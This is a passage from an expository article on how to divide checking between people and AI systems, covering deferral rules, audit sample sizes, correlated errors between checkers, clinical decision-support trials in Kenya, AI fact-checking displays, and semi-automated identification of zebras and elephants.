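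A more dangerous failure occurs when a program is confidently wrong about an unfamiliar kind of case, because every rule based on confidence will let that answer through. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) compares learned deferral with simple uncertainty thresholds, and treats robustness to unfamiliar cases as a requirement for using either in clinics. Retraining on local data can partly correct the problem. Dvijotham and colleagues tested a mammography AI trained on British and American data at a new American screening center, where its accuracy dropped. After they retrained only the deferral model on 8,783 local examinations, the AI and local readers together again outperformed either alone.

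An expert's accuracy can change too. Mou and colleagues cite a workshop in which 197 radiologists interpreted mammograms with a specificity of 82.7% early in the morning and 71.7% later in the morning. For a healthy woman whom the AI has correctly cleared, that would mean a rise in h from about 17% to 28%, enough to reverse many decisions to defer. Their own system tracks the expert's recent record and defers less when it worsens. It outperformed ordinary learning to defer in tests, but the experts were simulated. Like any deferral system, it can track the expert's performance only on the cases it defers. Similarly, the AI's mistakes on unchecked cases usually stay hidden.

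### Auditing the unchecked cases

A hospital can estimate how often the AI is wrong on unchecked cases by checking a random sample of them. Results from deferred cases can't replace this sample, because the deferral rule selected those cases for being different.

If a share q of the unchecked answers is wrong, the chance that a random sample of n contains no errors is (1 − q)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when n is about 3/q. An auditor who checks n cases and finds no errors can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n (the rule of three). Each error the auditor finds increases the sample needed to establish the same limit.

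| Error rate to rule out | Cases needed if the audit finds no errors | If it finds one | If it finds two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 120 |
| 1% | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

The hospital in the example needs to know whether its unchecked answers are wrong less than 1.16% of the time. An audit of 258 cases that finds no errors would be enough if the auditor never misses one. If auditors catch only 60% of errors, like the example's checkers, they need about 430 cases. Even if the true error rate is only half the limit, an audit of the minimum size has about a 22% chance of finding no errors, so it makes sense to plan a larger one.

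Rare errors require large audits. The Danish radiologists in the first section's example missed about one cancer for every 440 women they cleared. To show that software does better on the images it clears, auditors would have to check some 1,300 of them without finding a cancer, and considerably more to allow for the cancers that auditors miss. A small clinic might have to pool its audits with those of other clinics or wait for later diagnoses.

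The audit is a deliberate exception to the cost rule. If the unchecked answers are wrong 0.5% of the time, 258 checks will cost about $10,000 more than they save, but without them the hospital could not know that the rate was 0.5%. The hospital must also keep auditing, because a clean result in March does not cover new equipment installed in April. The audit measures only the average error rate, and an average of 1% might be 0.5% at nine sites and 5.5% at the tenth. A hospital that suspects a higher rate at one site or in one patient group should therefore draw a separate sample from it.

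### When workers decide how much to check

So far, the institution has chosen which cases to check and the checker has complied. Often the choice belongs to the worker, who can do a task by hand, give it to the AI and check the result carefully, or give it to the AI and barely look. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model that choice. Let w be the worker's accuracy, a the AI's accuracy, g the share of tasks the worker delegates, and φ the chance that the worker detects an AI error. A worker who detects an error redoes the task by hand. The share of tasks that end well is

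(1 − g)·w + g·a + g·(1 − a)·φ·w

The first term covers tasks the worker does alone, the second covers tasks the AI gets right, and the third covers AI errors that the worker detects and corrects. The product φ·w is d in the cost rule.

In their example, the AI is right 65% of the time and the worker 75%. Working alone, she would get 75 of 100 tasks right. If she delegates them all, the AI gets 35 wrong, and she must correct ten of those to match her own success rate. Since she succeeds at only three-quarters of the tasks she redoes, she has to detect 13.3 of the 35 errors, or 38%. If she detects fewer, delegation lowers the success rate. If she detected every error, 91 tasks would be done correctly, more than either would achieve alone. The formula favors delegation by assuming that she never spoils a right answer. If she spoiled 5% of them, she would have to detect about half the errors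 to break even.

Whether she checks that well depends on how much effort it takes and what she stands to gain. In the example, turning a failure into a success is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution, and each unit of her effort counts as a loss of one unit for her but only 0.3 for the institution. Suppose a task takes 2.5 units of effort by hand. If she delegates it without any check, the success rate falls by ten percentage points. She loses 1.4 units from the lower success rate but saves 2.5 in effort, so she is 1.1 better off. The institution loses 2.6 and gains 0.75 from her saved effort, so it is 1.85 worse off. Her decision is sensible for her and involves no laziness or automation bias. Workers who do check may also stop sooner than the institution would like. By the model's equations, even the most skilled verifier in the example would make about two-thirds of the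 maximum effort at this task and detect 58% of errors, while the institution would want her to make the full effort and detect 67%.

Behavior in the model changes abruptly because every delegated task brings the worker the same gain or loss, so a worker who gains from delegating one task gains from delegating them all. A worker who cannot detect any errors does everything by hand when a task takes 1.3 units of effort and delegates everything when it takes 1.5, and the success rate drops from 75% to 65%. Huang and colleagues also examine a version in which delegation becomes more burdensome to the worker as its share grows. The switch is then gradual, but workers still delegate too much.

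Improvements can lower the success rate near such a switch. If the AI's accuracy rises from 65% to 70%, unchecked delegation becomes attractive for any task that takes more than 0.7 units of effort, down from 1.4. A worker who cannot detect errors and used to do a one-unit task by hand, with 75% success, now delegates it and gets 70%. Better checking skill can have the same effect. For a task that takes 1.25 units, the worker starts to delegate once she is skilled enough that detecting about 22% of errors is worth the effort. This is well short of 38%, so success falls to about 71%.

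Huang and colleagues chose the values behind these figures to make the effects visible. They also fitted the model to one real clinician from the chest X-ray collection that Sun and colleagues used, as an illustration, not a test. Working alone, the clinician matched the expert labels on all 14 findings in 17 of 38 cases. With the AI's help, the clinician did so in 15 cases and took about a third less time. The AI alone did so in 14. The formula implies that the clinician detected roughly 9% of the AI's errors and needed to detect 28% to break even. But the 9% is based on the difference between 14 and 15 cases, so it is very weak evidence about this clinician, let alone others.

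If the model is broadly right, an institution can't rely on a better AI to raise quality, and should give workers an incentive to check. Huang and colleagues analyze one option, which is to pay for verification directly. In their example, a modest reward leads more workers to check what they delegate and shrinks the range of workers whose results get worse. But the institution has to be able to observe the checking, and recording that a radiologist opened an image is much easier than recording that she looked at it carefully.

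## When does a second checker catch what the first missed?

The cost rule in the previous section depends on d, the chance that a checker corrects a wrong answer. This can differ from the checker's general accuracy. A radiologist who reads 90% of images correctly will spot 90% of the AI's errors only if the images the AI misreads are no harder for her than the rest. If the AI fails mainly on blurred images, she may misread half of those too, and d will be no higher than 50%, however accurate she is on other images.

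A shared error is a case that both checkers get wrong. If each checker is wrong on 5% of cases and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on 0.25% of cases, or one in 400. The second check looks very effective in this calculation, but the result depends on the errors being unrelated.

### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the system accepts the majority's answer. The Airbus A310 used a pair of separately written programs to control its slats and flaps. The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether they do with 27 students at two American universities. Each student, told not to discuss the work,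 wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 trial cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. At those rates, if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same case about 127 times in the million. This happened 1,255 times, and on two cases eight programs failed together.

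A program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 cases, and one from the University of California, Irvine, failed on 936, including the same 323. If their failures had been unrelated, they would probably not have overlapped at all. The California program could not have corrected any of the Virginia program's errors, although comparing their outputs could still have revealed an error if the two wrong outputs differed. The Virginia program would have been a useful check on the California one, because it was right on 613 of the 936 cases that the California program got wrong.

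The common faults that Knight and Leveson examined turned up at both universities, so copying is an unlikely explanation. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding, but this fault made more than one program fail on the same case only eight times. Other students forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. This oversight caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and whenever the second program failed, so did the first. The same mistake can therefore produce almost no overlap in failures or complete overlap, and finding out which requires counting the cases.

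Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 cases are easy, with a 2% chance of error for each of two checkers, and 100 are hard, with a 30% chance. Each checker is wrong on 48 cases, or 4.8%. Multiplying the two rates gives an expected 2.3 shared errors. But the hard cases alone produce nine, and the total is about 9.4, four times the expected number, even though neither checker has influenced the other. In general, the rate of shared errors exceeds the product of the two error rates by the covariance between how hard a case is for one checker and how hard it is for the other. It is therefore worth looking for a second checker that finds the first one's hard cases easy and its easy cases harder, since the covariance would then be negative and shared errors would be rarer than the product of the two rates.

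The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded only that multiple versions may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that they are useless. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), the issue is current again because AI has made programs easy to write, and people have started to generate many versions from one specification.

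### The paired-error audit

Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser propose in *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) that before a hospital adopts a language model as a second reader, it count how often the model and its clinicians err on the same cases. Clinicians first record a diagnosis and plan without seeing the model's output. The hospital then runs a fixed version of the model on the same information and scores both answers against a reference standard chosen in advance. Each case falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the clinician, the model, both or neither erred. The table shows the paper's worked example, which uses invented figures.

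| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 | 905 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 | 95 |
| Total | 925 | 75 | 1,000 |

Clinicians are wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%, so if their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71%. The observed rate is 1.5% (95% confidence interval 0.9% to 2.5%), or 2.1 times as high. The hospital should conclude that the errors are related and that it can't multiply the two error rates to predict how safe the pair will be. The correlation coefficient is only about 0.10, but when errors are uncommon, a correlation this weak is enough to double the number of shared errors.

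The model could still catch most of the clinicians' errors. It is right in 80 of the 95 cases they get wrong (84%), compared with the 92.5% expected if its errors were independent of theirs. Clinicians are right in 60 of the 75 cases the model gets wrong (80%, compared with 90.5%). These figures are upper limits on what each could catch, because someone still has to recognize which answer is right. Amoei and colleagues would send disagreements to an independent second clinician, who would review at least 140 of every 1,000 cases here but never see those in which the first clinician and the model gave the same wrong answer. The 60 errors that only the model makes add to this workload and also create a risk, because clinicians who adopt the model's answers will get cases wrong that they would have got right.

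Amoei and colleagues suggest that the hospital set a limit on shared errors in advance, such as 1.2 times the rate expected if errors were independent. In the example, that limit is 0.86%. The whole confidence interval lies above it, so the hospital would reject the model. They also suggest a stricter limit for cases where an error could do serious harm. If the shared errors are concentrated in one kind of case, the hospital can use the model only for the others.

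A limit on the ratio of shared errors to the number expected by chance can penalize accuracy. Suppose a better model is wrong in only 2% of cases, and clinicians also make half of those errors. That leaves ten shared errors per 1,000 cases instead of 15. But if the errors were independent, only 1.9 would now be shared, so the ratio rises to more than five. A very accurate model's remaining errors may well be in the hardest cases, so its ratio is likely to be high. A hospital should therefore also compare the number of shared errors with the number that would remain with a second clinician or with no second reader.

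The limit also determines how large the audit must be. To pass, the entire confidence interval has to lie below 1.2 times the expected rate. An audit of 1,000 cases would have to find no more than two shared errors, when chance alone would produce about seven. Amoei and colleagues calculate that a pair of checkers with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits this size, and 60% of audits with 20,000 cases. By the same method, a 90% chance of passing requires roughly 40,000 cases. A hospital that wanted only to rule out a doubling of shared errors would need about 2,500 cases.

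Few hospitals could judge 20,000 cases against a reference standard, let alone do it again after each material software update, as Amoei and colleagues recommend. They know of no published audit of this kind that compares unaided clinicians with a fixed language model on a hospital's own cases. Smaller audits can still find a large overlap, as in the example, but they can't show that there is no overlap.

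### Who answers first

The best evidence on whether doctors and language models make the same errors comes from *Human-AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller and colleagues, 2025), which compared both on the same 2,133 written cases. Amoei and colleagues report that doctors' errors differed from models' errors more than different models' errors differed from each other. A clinic that already uses one model may therefore gain more from a human second opinion than from another model of equal accuracy. However, nobody examined or questioned a real patient in these written cases, and the finding covers only answers that doctors and models gave separately.

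The separation between a first and second checker is easily lost. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 American physicians to two ways of working with a customized GPT-4. One group had the AI's help from the start. The other answered alone, then pasted the case and their answers into the system for a second opinion. The team had instructed the model to complete its own analysis before considering the physician's.

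The model's answers overlapped more with a physician's when the model answered second. In 29 sampled cases where it answered second, its list of diagnoses included all three of the physician's 48% of the time. In 29 matched cases where it answered first, its list included all three diagnoses that a physician had given for the same case 3% of the time. The recommended next steps overlapped by 52% when the model answered second and 24% when it answered first.

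The team did this analysis only after noticing the pattern in transcripts, and the 48% and 3% figures represent 14 cases and one case. The model also gave five diagnoses, so it could repeat the physician's three and still add two. The overlap therefore doesn't prove that the model left out a better diagnosis. But a hospital that treated this agreement as confirmation would be counting the physician's opinion twice.

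Letting the AI answer first carries the opposite risk, that the physician will accept its errors. Average scores in this trial showed no harm from this order. Physicians scored 85% when the AI went first, 82% when it went second and 75% without it. The difference between the AI-first and AI-second groups was not statistically significant overall, though the AI-first group did 8.9 percentage points better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone averaged 87%, so physicians had much to gain from following it. The trial used the same six cases as the 50-physician trial that Sánchez reports, and a larger set might have included more cases where the AI was wrong.

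A hospital can avoid choosing whether the physician or the model goes first by giving the model the case without the physician's answer, hiding the model's answer until the physician has committed to a diagnosis, and then comparing the two. Amoei and colleagues recommend something similar, with clinicians judging first or in parallel and disagreement serving as a warning.

### AI as the checker of people

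Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, thought that a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. An AI tool displayed a yellow alert on her screen to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a whoosh through her stethoscope, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital heart defect. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) quotes her as saying she would otherwise have missed it. A second checker with different weaknesses can catch this kind of error. The boy's heart rate was already in the record, but his ordinary symptoms had drawn her attention elsewhere.

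The alert came from AI Consult, a tool used by the Kenyan clinic network Penda Health. A language model reviews the record in the background as the clinician works, but she makes every decision. A green mark means no concern, yellow means there is advice she may open, and red means there is a warning she must acknowledge before continuing.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on 39,849 visits at 15 clinics where Penda had given an AI decision support tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. Independent physicians reviewed the records of a random sample of visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (in about 29% of visits, compared with 35% without it) and 13% fewer treatment errors (about 49%, compared with 57%). OpenAI, which makes the underlying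 model, funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the reviewers.

The tool also ran in the background for the clinicians who couldn't see it, so the study can show how often reviewers found an error under each final color.

| Part of the visit | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Tests ordered | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
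| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

The tool's colors were informative for diagnosis and treatment but made no difference for tests. Reviewers still found errors in one in five diagnoses and one in three treatments that the tool had marked green, so a green mark is a poor reason to stop checking. Some of these apparent errors may be disputable, since two reviewers of the same visit agreed only modestly better than chance on whether it contained an error.

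A warning also helps only if someone acts on it. At first, clinicians with the tool left a red warning unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same as colleagues who couldn't see the warnings. Penda made the software faster, coached its staff and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers, and the rate then fell to 20%. The reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% in the first month, too small to distinguish from chance, and the 13% reduction came afterward.

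A later randomized trial (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*) measured outcomes for 9,691 patients treated by 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore found no clear benefit to patients but did not rule out a modest one. Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the records again found more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans in the group with the tool.

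Correcting many errors in the records may prevent few failures within two weeks, because failure was rare in both groups and a patient's recovery depends on much besides the consultation. Another reason may be that clinicians often did not take the advice. In a review of 1,000 red alerts, experts rated 92% of the AI's advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the clinician's response justified only 28.4% of the time. Unlike in the earlier study, nobody introduced extra incentives to use the tool. The review covered only red alerts, so it cannot show how many errors the AI missed.

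### AI as the checker of AI

Checking one model's work with another is cheap, but the second may miss the same errors. The AI judges that Fox and colleagues tested on clinical notes were good at spotting added or altered facts but close to chance at spotting omissions. Eight answers from the same judge were little better than one. Combining them raised its score on omissions by only 0.01 to 0.05, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best of these judges flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete ones, so its flags were almost no help in telling whether a fact was missing.

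Switching to another company's model helped only partly. When Fox and colleagues repeated two of the tests with one, it scored about 0.95 on added or altered facts but 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions. One version caught about a fifth of the omissions with few false alarms, which no judge of that type had managed with the first model. But the new model could reason before answering and the original judges could not, so the change of company may not explain the improvement.

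Changing the task so that the AI listed the facts and then checked each one helped more. Two methods did this. In the less sensitive one, the AI listed the facts without seeing the note. This method flagged only 24.6% of the notes with omissions, along with 2.7% of the complete ones, and it named the missing fact, such as an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin. It was especially likely to miss an omission when the same fact appeared elsewhere in the note, for example when an examination finding was missing from the examination section but was mentioned in the summary.

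In the experiment that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of omissions and a similar share of other errors. They were reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients, not clinical notes, so the comparison is only rough.

Having models discuss a case doesn't guarantee independent judgments either. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which pressure to reach consensus suppressed a correct minority view. It adds that any advantage of discussion may come largely from generating more answers, which a single model can do on its own.

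### Showing evidence without the verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments at Google DeepMind on how to combine human and AI checks. The task was to decide whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. The test set had 1,918 sentences, each with a trusted label from high-quality raters. The human checkers were paid, non-specialist online workers who could search the web.

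The AI checker broke each sentence into claims, searched for evidence, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The team ran it 50 times per sentence and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict, and was fairly well calibrated. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual workers and 80.6% for a majority vote among several workers.

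The workers' majority was more accurate than the AI on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less (71.3% against 60.5%), even though these averages make the workers look redundant. Using the workers' answers for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, better than either alone. The team chose the 62% cutoff on the same sentences it used to measure the result, which inflates the figure a little, but a range of cutoffs gave an improvement.

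The overall figures imply that the AI was right on about 92% of the remaining sentences and the workers on about 82%. Both were less accurate on the difficult sentences, as in the software experiment, but accuracy fell by about 32 percentage points for the AI and only 11 for the workers. Deferral worked because the AI and the workers only partly shared the same errors, and the AI's confidence helped identify the sentences where the workers were more likely to be right.

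Jain and colleagues then asked whether the AI could help the workers with those 280 sentences, although it was worse at them than the workers. They compared unassisted workers with nine groups who saw different parts of the AI's output. Assisted workers did significantly better only when they saw the search results and selected quotations without the AI's reasoning, verdict or confidence.

| What workers saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
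|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% correct | 61.5% correct |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% correct | 64.0% correct (no significant change) |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% correct | Significantly worse than with no assistance |
| Search results only | No significant change | No significant change |
| Two AI arguments for opposite verdicts | No significant change | No significant change |

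The fuller display, which showed the AI's verdict with its reasoning, helped workers most when the AI was right and was among the most harmful when it was wrong. Workers who saw it tended to adopt the verdict, including when it was wrong, and adding the confidence figure did not prevent this. With quotations, workers had something to check and drew the conclusion themselves.

The team then collected enough ratings with quotations to take majority votes. The workers' accuracy reached 84.5% on the 280 sentences, and the combined system's accuracy on the full set rose from 89.3% to 91.3%. Some of that gain may come from practice, because workers from the earlier experiments could take part again.

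A final round supports that suspicion. Individual workers without assistance were now right 82.7% of the time on the full set, up from 75.1%, and combining their majority votes with the AI's answers gave 90.3%. Quotations no longer significantly improved accuracy on the difficult sentences, and showing the AI's full output with its verdict and confidence made the workers significantly less accurate than having no help at all. It is uncertain whether professional experts would respond the same way, but they would start with more practice than these workers had, so a display that helps beginners could already be wrong for them.

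## How is checking divided in conservation?

In the Google DeepMind experiments, people settled about one sentence in seven. Ecologists who count Grévy's zebras from photographs have cut the human share much further, in one case to fewer than one comparison in a hundred. The species is endangered and lives in Kenya and southern Ethiopia. Each zebra has its own stripe pattern, so individuals can be counted from photographs if someone can tell which photographs show the same animal.

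*Wildbook* (Berger-Wolf, Holmberg and colleagues, 2017) describes the Great Grévy's Rally of January 2016, a two-day count of Grévy's zebras in which volunteers in 121 cars took 40,810 photographs. Software and human reviewers identified 1,942 individual zebras, from which the team estimated a population of 2,250, give or take 93. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) adopted the result as the official figure in its Red List, a catalog of species' extinction risk.

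### What a matching error does to the count

Volunteers can't photograph every zebra, so the team used a method called mark-recapture. If n animals appear on the first day, K on the second and k on both, the estimated population is

N = K·n / k

The estimate assumes that the share of second-day animals already seen on the first day matches the share of the whole population seen on the first day. If each day's photographs show 200 zebras and 100 of them appear on both days, the estimate is 400. If the reviewers fail to recognize ten of those 100, the number of matches falls to 90 and the estimate rises to 444. If they instead mistake ten new zebras for ones seen on the first day, the number of matches rises to 110 and the estimate falls to 364.

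A missed match therefore makes a species look safer than it is, and a wrong match makes it look rarer. Berger-Wolf and colleagues write that human observers tend to overcount because they mistake one animal for two. The published margin of 93 doesn't account for either error, because the formula assumes every identification is correct. If the 2016 count had missed 5% of the true matches between the two days, the estimate would have been about 110 zebras too high.

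### From photographs to individuals

In *Adapting the re-ID challenge for static sensors* (2024), Sundaresan, Parham and colleagues applied a largely automated method to two image collections. One held 5,464 photographs from the 2016 and 2018 rallies in Meru County, Kenya. The other held 8.9 million images that 70 camera traps (unattended automatic cameras) took over two years at Kenya's Mpala Research Centre.

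The first stage is filtering. For the camera traps, one program draws a box around each zebra and crops the image to it. Another separates Grévy's zebras from the more common plains zebras and keeps only views of the right side, because an animal's two sides have different stripes. A third program, trained on 10,229 crops that two people had sorted, scores how clearly each crop shows the markings on the hip and shoulder. Little of the Mpala collection passed these filters, as the table shows.

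| After this filter | What remained |
|---|---|
| None | 8.9 million images |
| A zebra is visible | 84,383 images |
| It is a Grévy's zebra seen from the right | 23,512 crops from 3,338 encounters |
| The encounter was in daylight | 1,138 encounters |
| The best crop shows the hip and shoulder clearly | 734 crops |
| The crop is not blurred | 685 crops |

In the second stage, a program called Hotspotter compares the texture of each crop with the others and ranks the most likely matches. People don't have to compare the rest of the roughly 234,000 pairs that the 685 crops could form.

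In the third stage, a program called VAMP examines each listed pair and gives it a weight. A positive weight means the two crops probably show the same zebra, a negative weight means they probably don't, and a weight further from zero means more confidence.

An algorithm called LCA (Local Clusterings and their Alternatives) then sorts the crops into groups, one for each zebra. It scores a grouping by adding the weights of pairs in the same group and subtracting the weights of pairs split between groups. In an invented example with three crops, the pair A and B has a weight of +5, B and C has +1, and A and C has −2. Putting all three together scores 5 + 1 − 2 = 4. Keeping A and B together and C apart scores 5 − (1 − 2) = 6, the highest score of any grouping.

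The margin over the next-best grouping is only 2, so a small change in one weight could reverse the result. LCA searches for close calls like this and gets further comparisons from VAMP, then from a person if the result is still unclear. Here, the next comparison might be whether B and C show the same zebra. Comparing A and B again would be of little use, because every grouping that separates them scores at least 8 points less than the best one. If the person says B and C match and their weight rises from 1 to 6, putting all three together scores 9 and keeping C apart scores 1, so C joins the group. The process ends when every group is clearly better than its alternatives.

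This is a form of deferral, but it depends on more than the program's confidence in a single answer. LCA can leave a doubtful pair unreviewed if the other photographs already show where both crops belong. The reviewer doesn't need to know the zebras, only to judge whether two pictures match.

### What 120 decisions bought

| | Rally photographs | Camera traps |
|---|---|---|
| Crops compared | 4,142 | 685 |
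| Automated comparisons | 13,307 | 5,403 |
| Human decisions | 120 | 331 |
| Human decisions per 100 crops | 3 | 48 |
| Result | Estimates of 349 zebras in 2016 and 371 in 2018 | 173 individuals identified |

Sundaresan and colleagues report that the 2016 estimate was within 4.6% of the "ground-truth" figure of 366 and the 2018 estimate within 0.5% of 373. But the reference figures are also mark-recapture estimates from the same rallies, with margins of 27 and 29. The agreement shows that the new procedure nearly reproduces the older, more laborious one, but it doesn't rule out an error that both share, such as a bias in which zebras the volunteers managed to photograph. The reference figures also depend on which photographs count as usable. Under an ordinary quality standard, the 2018 figure is 399 instead of 373, a larger difference than the new procedure introduced in either year.

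The count of 120 human decisions excludes much of the human work. In the rally collection, people had already drawn the boxes and labeled the species, side and quality of every animal. They had also trimmed each of the 4,142 crops by hand to the hip and shoulder. Without the trimming, LCA needed 352 human decisions, so the trimming saved 232. That saving would not be worth the effort if people had to repeat the trimming, but Sundaresan and colleagues also trained a program to do it.

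The camera traps are a better guide to routine use, and each crop there needed about 17 times as many human decisions. That is still far less checking than a ranking program alone would require. Sundaresan and colleagues say that with such a program, a person typically has to look at five to ten candidates per crop, which would mean at least 3,400 comparisons at Mpala instead of 331.

Nobody knows how many of the 173 identities are correct. Local ecologists estimate that about 150 Grévy's zebras currently visit Mpala over repeated seasons, and only four live there permanently. The extra identities could be animals passing through or single zebras that the process recorded as two. Sundaresan and colleagues think the first explanation is likely, but they also warn that reviewers who reject an ambiguous match inflate the number of identities.

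Two kinds of error can escape human review entirely. If Hotspotter doesn't list a true match, the pair may never be compared. If VAMP is wrong about a pair but scores it with high confidence, the margin looks large enough that LCA isn't triggered to request a human review. Having many photographs of a zebra gives some protection, because a wrong match will usually conflict with other pairs in the group, but a zebra photographed only once or twice has little protection.

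### What the filter throws away

The filter makes far more decisions than the reviewers do. At Mpala it dropped 2,200 of the 3,338 encounters because they happened at night, when the cameras' images are poorer. It also kept only one crop per encounter, so if two zebras walked past together, one of them was left out of the data.

Sundaresan and colleagues defend this strict filtering by arguing that mark-recapture tolerates unseen animals much better than misidentified ones. They cite earlier experiments in which similar filtering greatly reduced human work and barely changed the count. This argument holds if the discarded animals resemble the ones that remain. If some zebras visit the waterholes mainly after dark, the filter would repeatedly remove them, and care over the 331 decisions would not restore them to the data. Matching night crops against the daytime groups might reduce this problem.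 When the team tried it with 25 of the best night crops, Hotspotter put the right animal among its top few candidates for 20 of them.

### Checking pairs to measure the error

Fully automatic counts can be badly wrong. Perez, Sheldon and colleagues (2023), in *Human-in-the-Loop Visual Re-ID for Population Size Estimation*, ran a leading recognition program on photographs of 34 macaques, and a standard grouping method gave a count of 80. Their solution uses human decisions to correct the total, without requiring people to sort every photograph.

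The method counts each photograph as 1/(1 + d) of an animal, where d is the number of other photographs of the same animal in the collection. Four photographs of one macaque count as a quarter each and add up to one, so the sum over all photographs is the number of animals. To estimate the sum, the method draws a sample of photographs, pairs each with a sample of others, and asks a person whether each pair shows the same animal. It draws similar-looking pairs more often because they are more likely to be informative, then corrects for the uneven sampling.

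Across seven animal collections, this often cut the error from around 80% to below 20% after people had checked less than 0.002% of the pairs. In a collection the size of the zebra rally's, that would be about 170 decisions, close to LCA's 120. With LCA, people check only close calls, whereas Perez and colleagues give every pair some chance of being checked, including pairs the program is sure about. Their method can therefore detect confident mistakes and attach a margin of error to the total, and a team can stop checking when that margin is narrow enough. The method assumes that the person's answers are right. It also doesn't identify the animals, so a team that wants to follow a particular zebra between waterholes still needs something like LCA.

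### ElephantBook keeps a person on every match

Elephants have no stripes to tell them apart by, so identifying one usually takes an expert who knows the herd. ElephantBook, the main example at the 2022 workshop, has a person confirm every identification. The paper *ElephantBook* (Kulits, Wall and colleagues, 2021) explains how the system works at the Mara Elephant Project in Kenya.

Once the rangers return with their photographs, someone draws a box around each elephant and gives it the same number in every picture. That person then fills in the descriptive code, which covers sex, age, tusks and any tears or holes in the ears. A program called CurvRank compares the ear's outline with those on file. The code and the outline together determine the order of the list of possible matches, and a person chooses from that list.

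When the database held two earlier sightings of an elephant, the correct match was among the first five candidates in 66.7% of cases and among the first 15 in 92.9%. Seven undergraduates without expertise supplied the codes, which suggests that a project can spread the work beyond its one or two specialists. But the test covered only a few dozen elephants, and Kulits and colleagues expect matching to get harder as the database grows toward the Mara's 2,500. A person checking the candidates can reject a wrong one more easily than identify an elephant missing from the list. In the 7% of cases where the right elephant is not among the first 15, a user who stops there will either pick a lookalike or register a known elephant as new.

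ElephantBook is slower than the zebra method, but its users need to track individual elephants. The Mara Elephant Project wants to know which elephants raid crops, because raiders tend to do it again. A mistaken identity would attach one elephant's history to another. In a census, a wrong match and a missed match can cancel out, leaving the estimate still good. It therefore makes sense to check every identification when people will act on individual ones, and to check selectively when only the total matters. *Spotted* (2026), a study of hyenas and leopards, reports that teams still often have people verify the software's proposed matches, because full automation makes mistakes.

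### When the animal won't wait

Users of Kulits and colleagues' system usually enter a sighting after the rangers return from the field, but some wildlife decisions must be made much faster. Suppose a camera at a wind farm detects an eagle one kilometer away, flying toward a turbine at 15 meters a second. The eagle will arrive in 67 seconds, and the blades need part of that time to slow down. If a person takes 30 seconds to confirm the bird's identity, it may well be too late to save it. A needless shutdown loses only some electricity, so it would be reasonable to let the software stop the turbine first and have a person review the images later.

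A ship traveling at ten knots takes about 16 minutes to reach a whale five kilometers ahead, which gives someone enough time to look at the image or listen to the recording before warning the captain. Human confirmation could prevent false alarms that might lead crews to ignore the warnings. Under the cost rule, a check becomes less valuable as it uses up the time left to act on the result.

To find the misses in either case, someone would have to watch for eagles or whales independently, or search for carcasses.

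### Advice drawn from published studies

A manager can learn whether a species is in trouble by counting animals, but needs other evidence to decide what to do about it. The Conservation Evidence database at the University of Cambridge summarizes studies of what works, such as whether a given kind of habitat restoration benefits bats. By 2026 it covered 4,120 conservation actions and 9,550 studies (Conservation Evidence, 2026). A language model could make the database much easier to search, if the model's answers are faithful to the studies.

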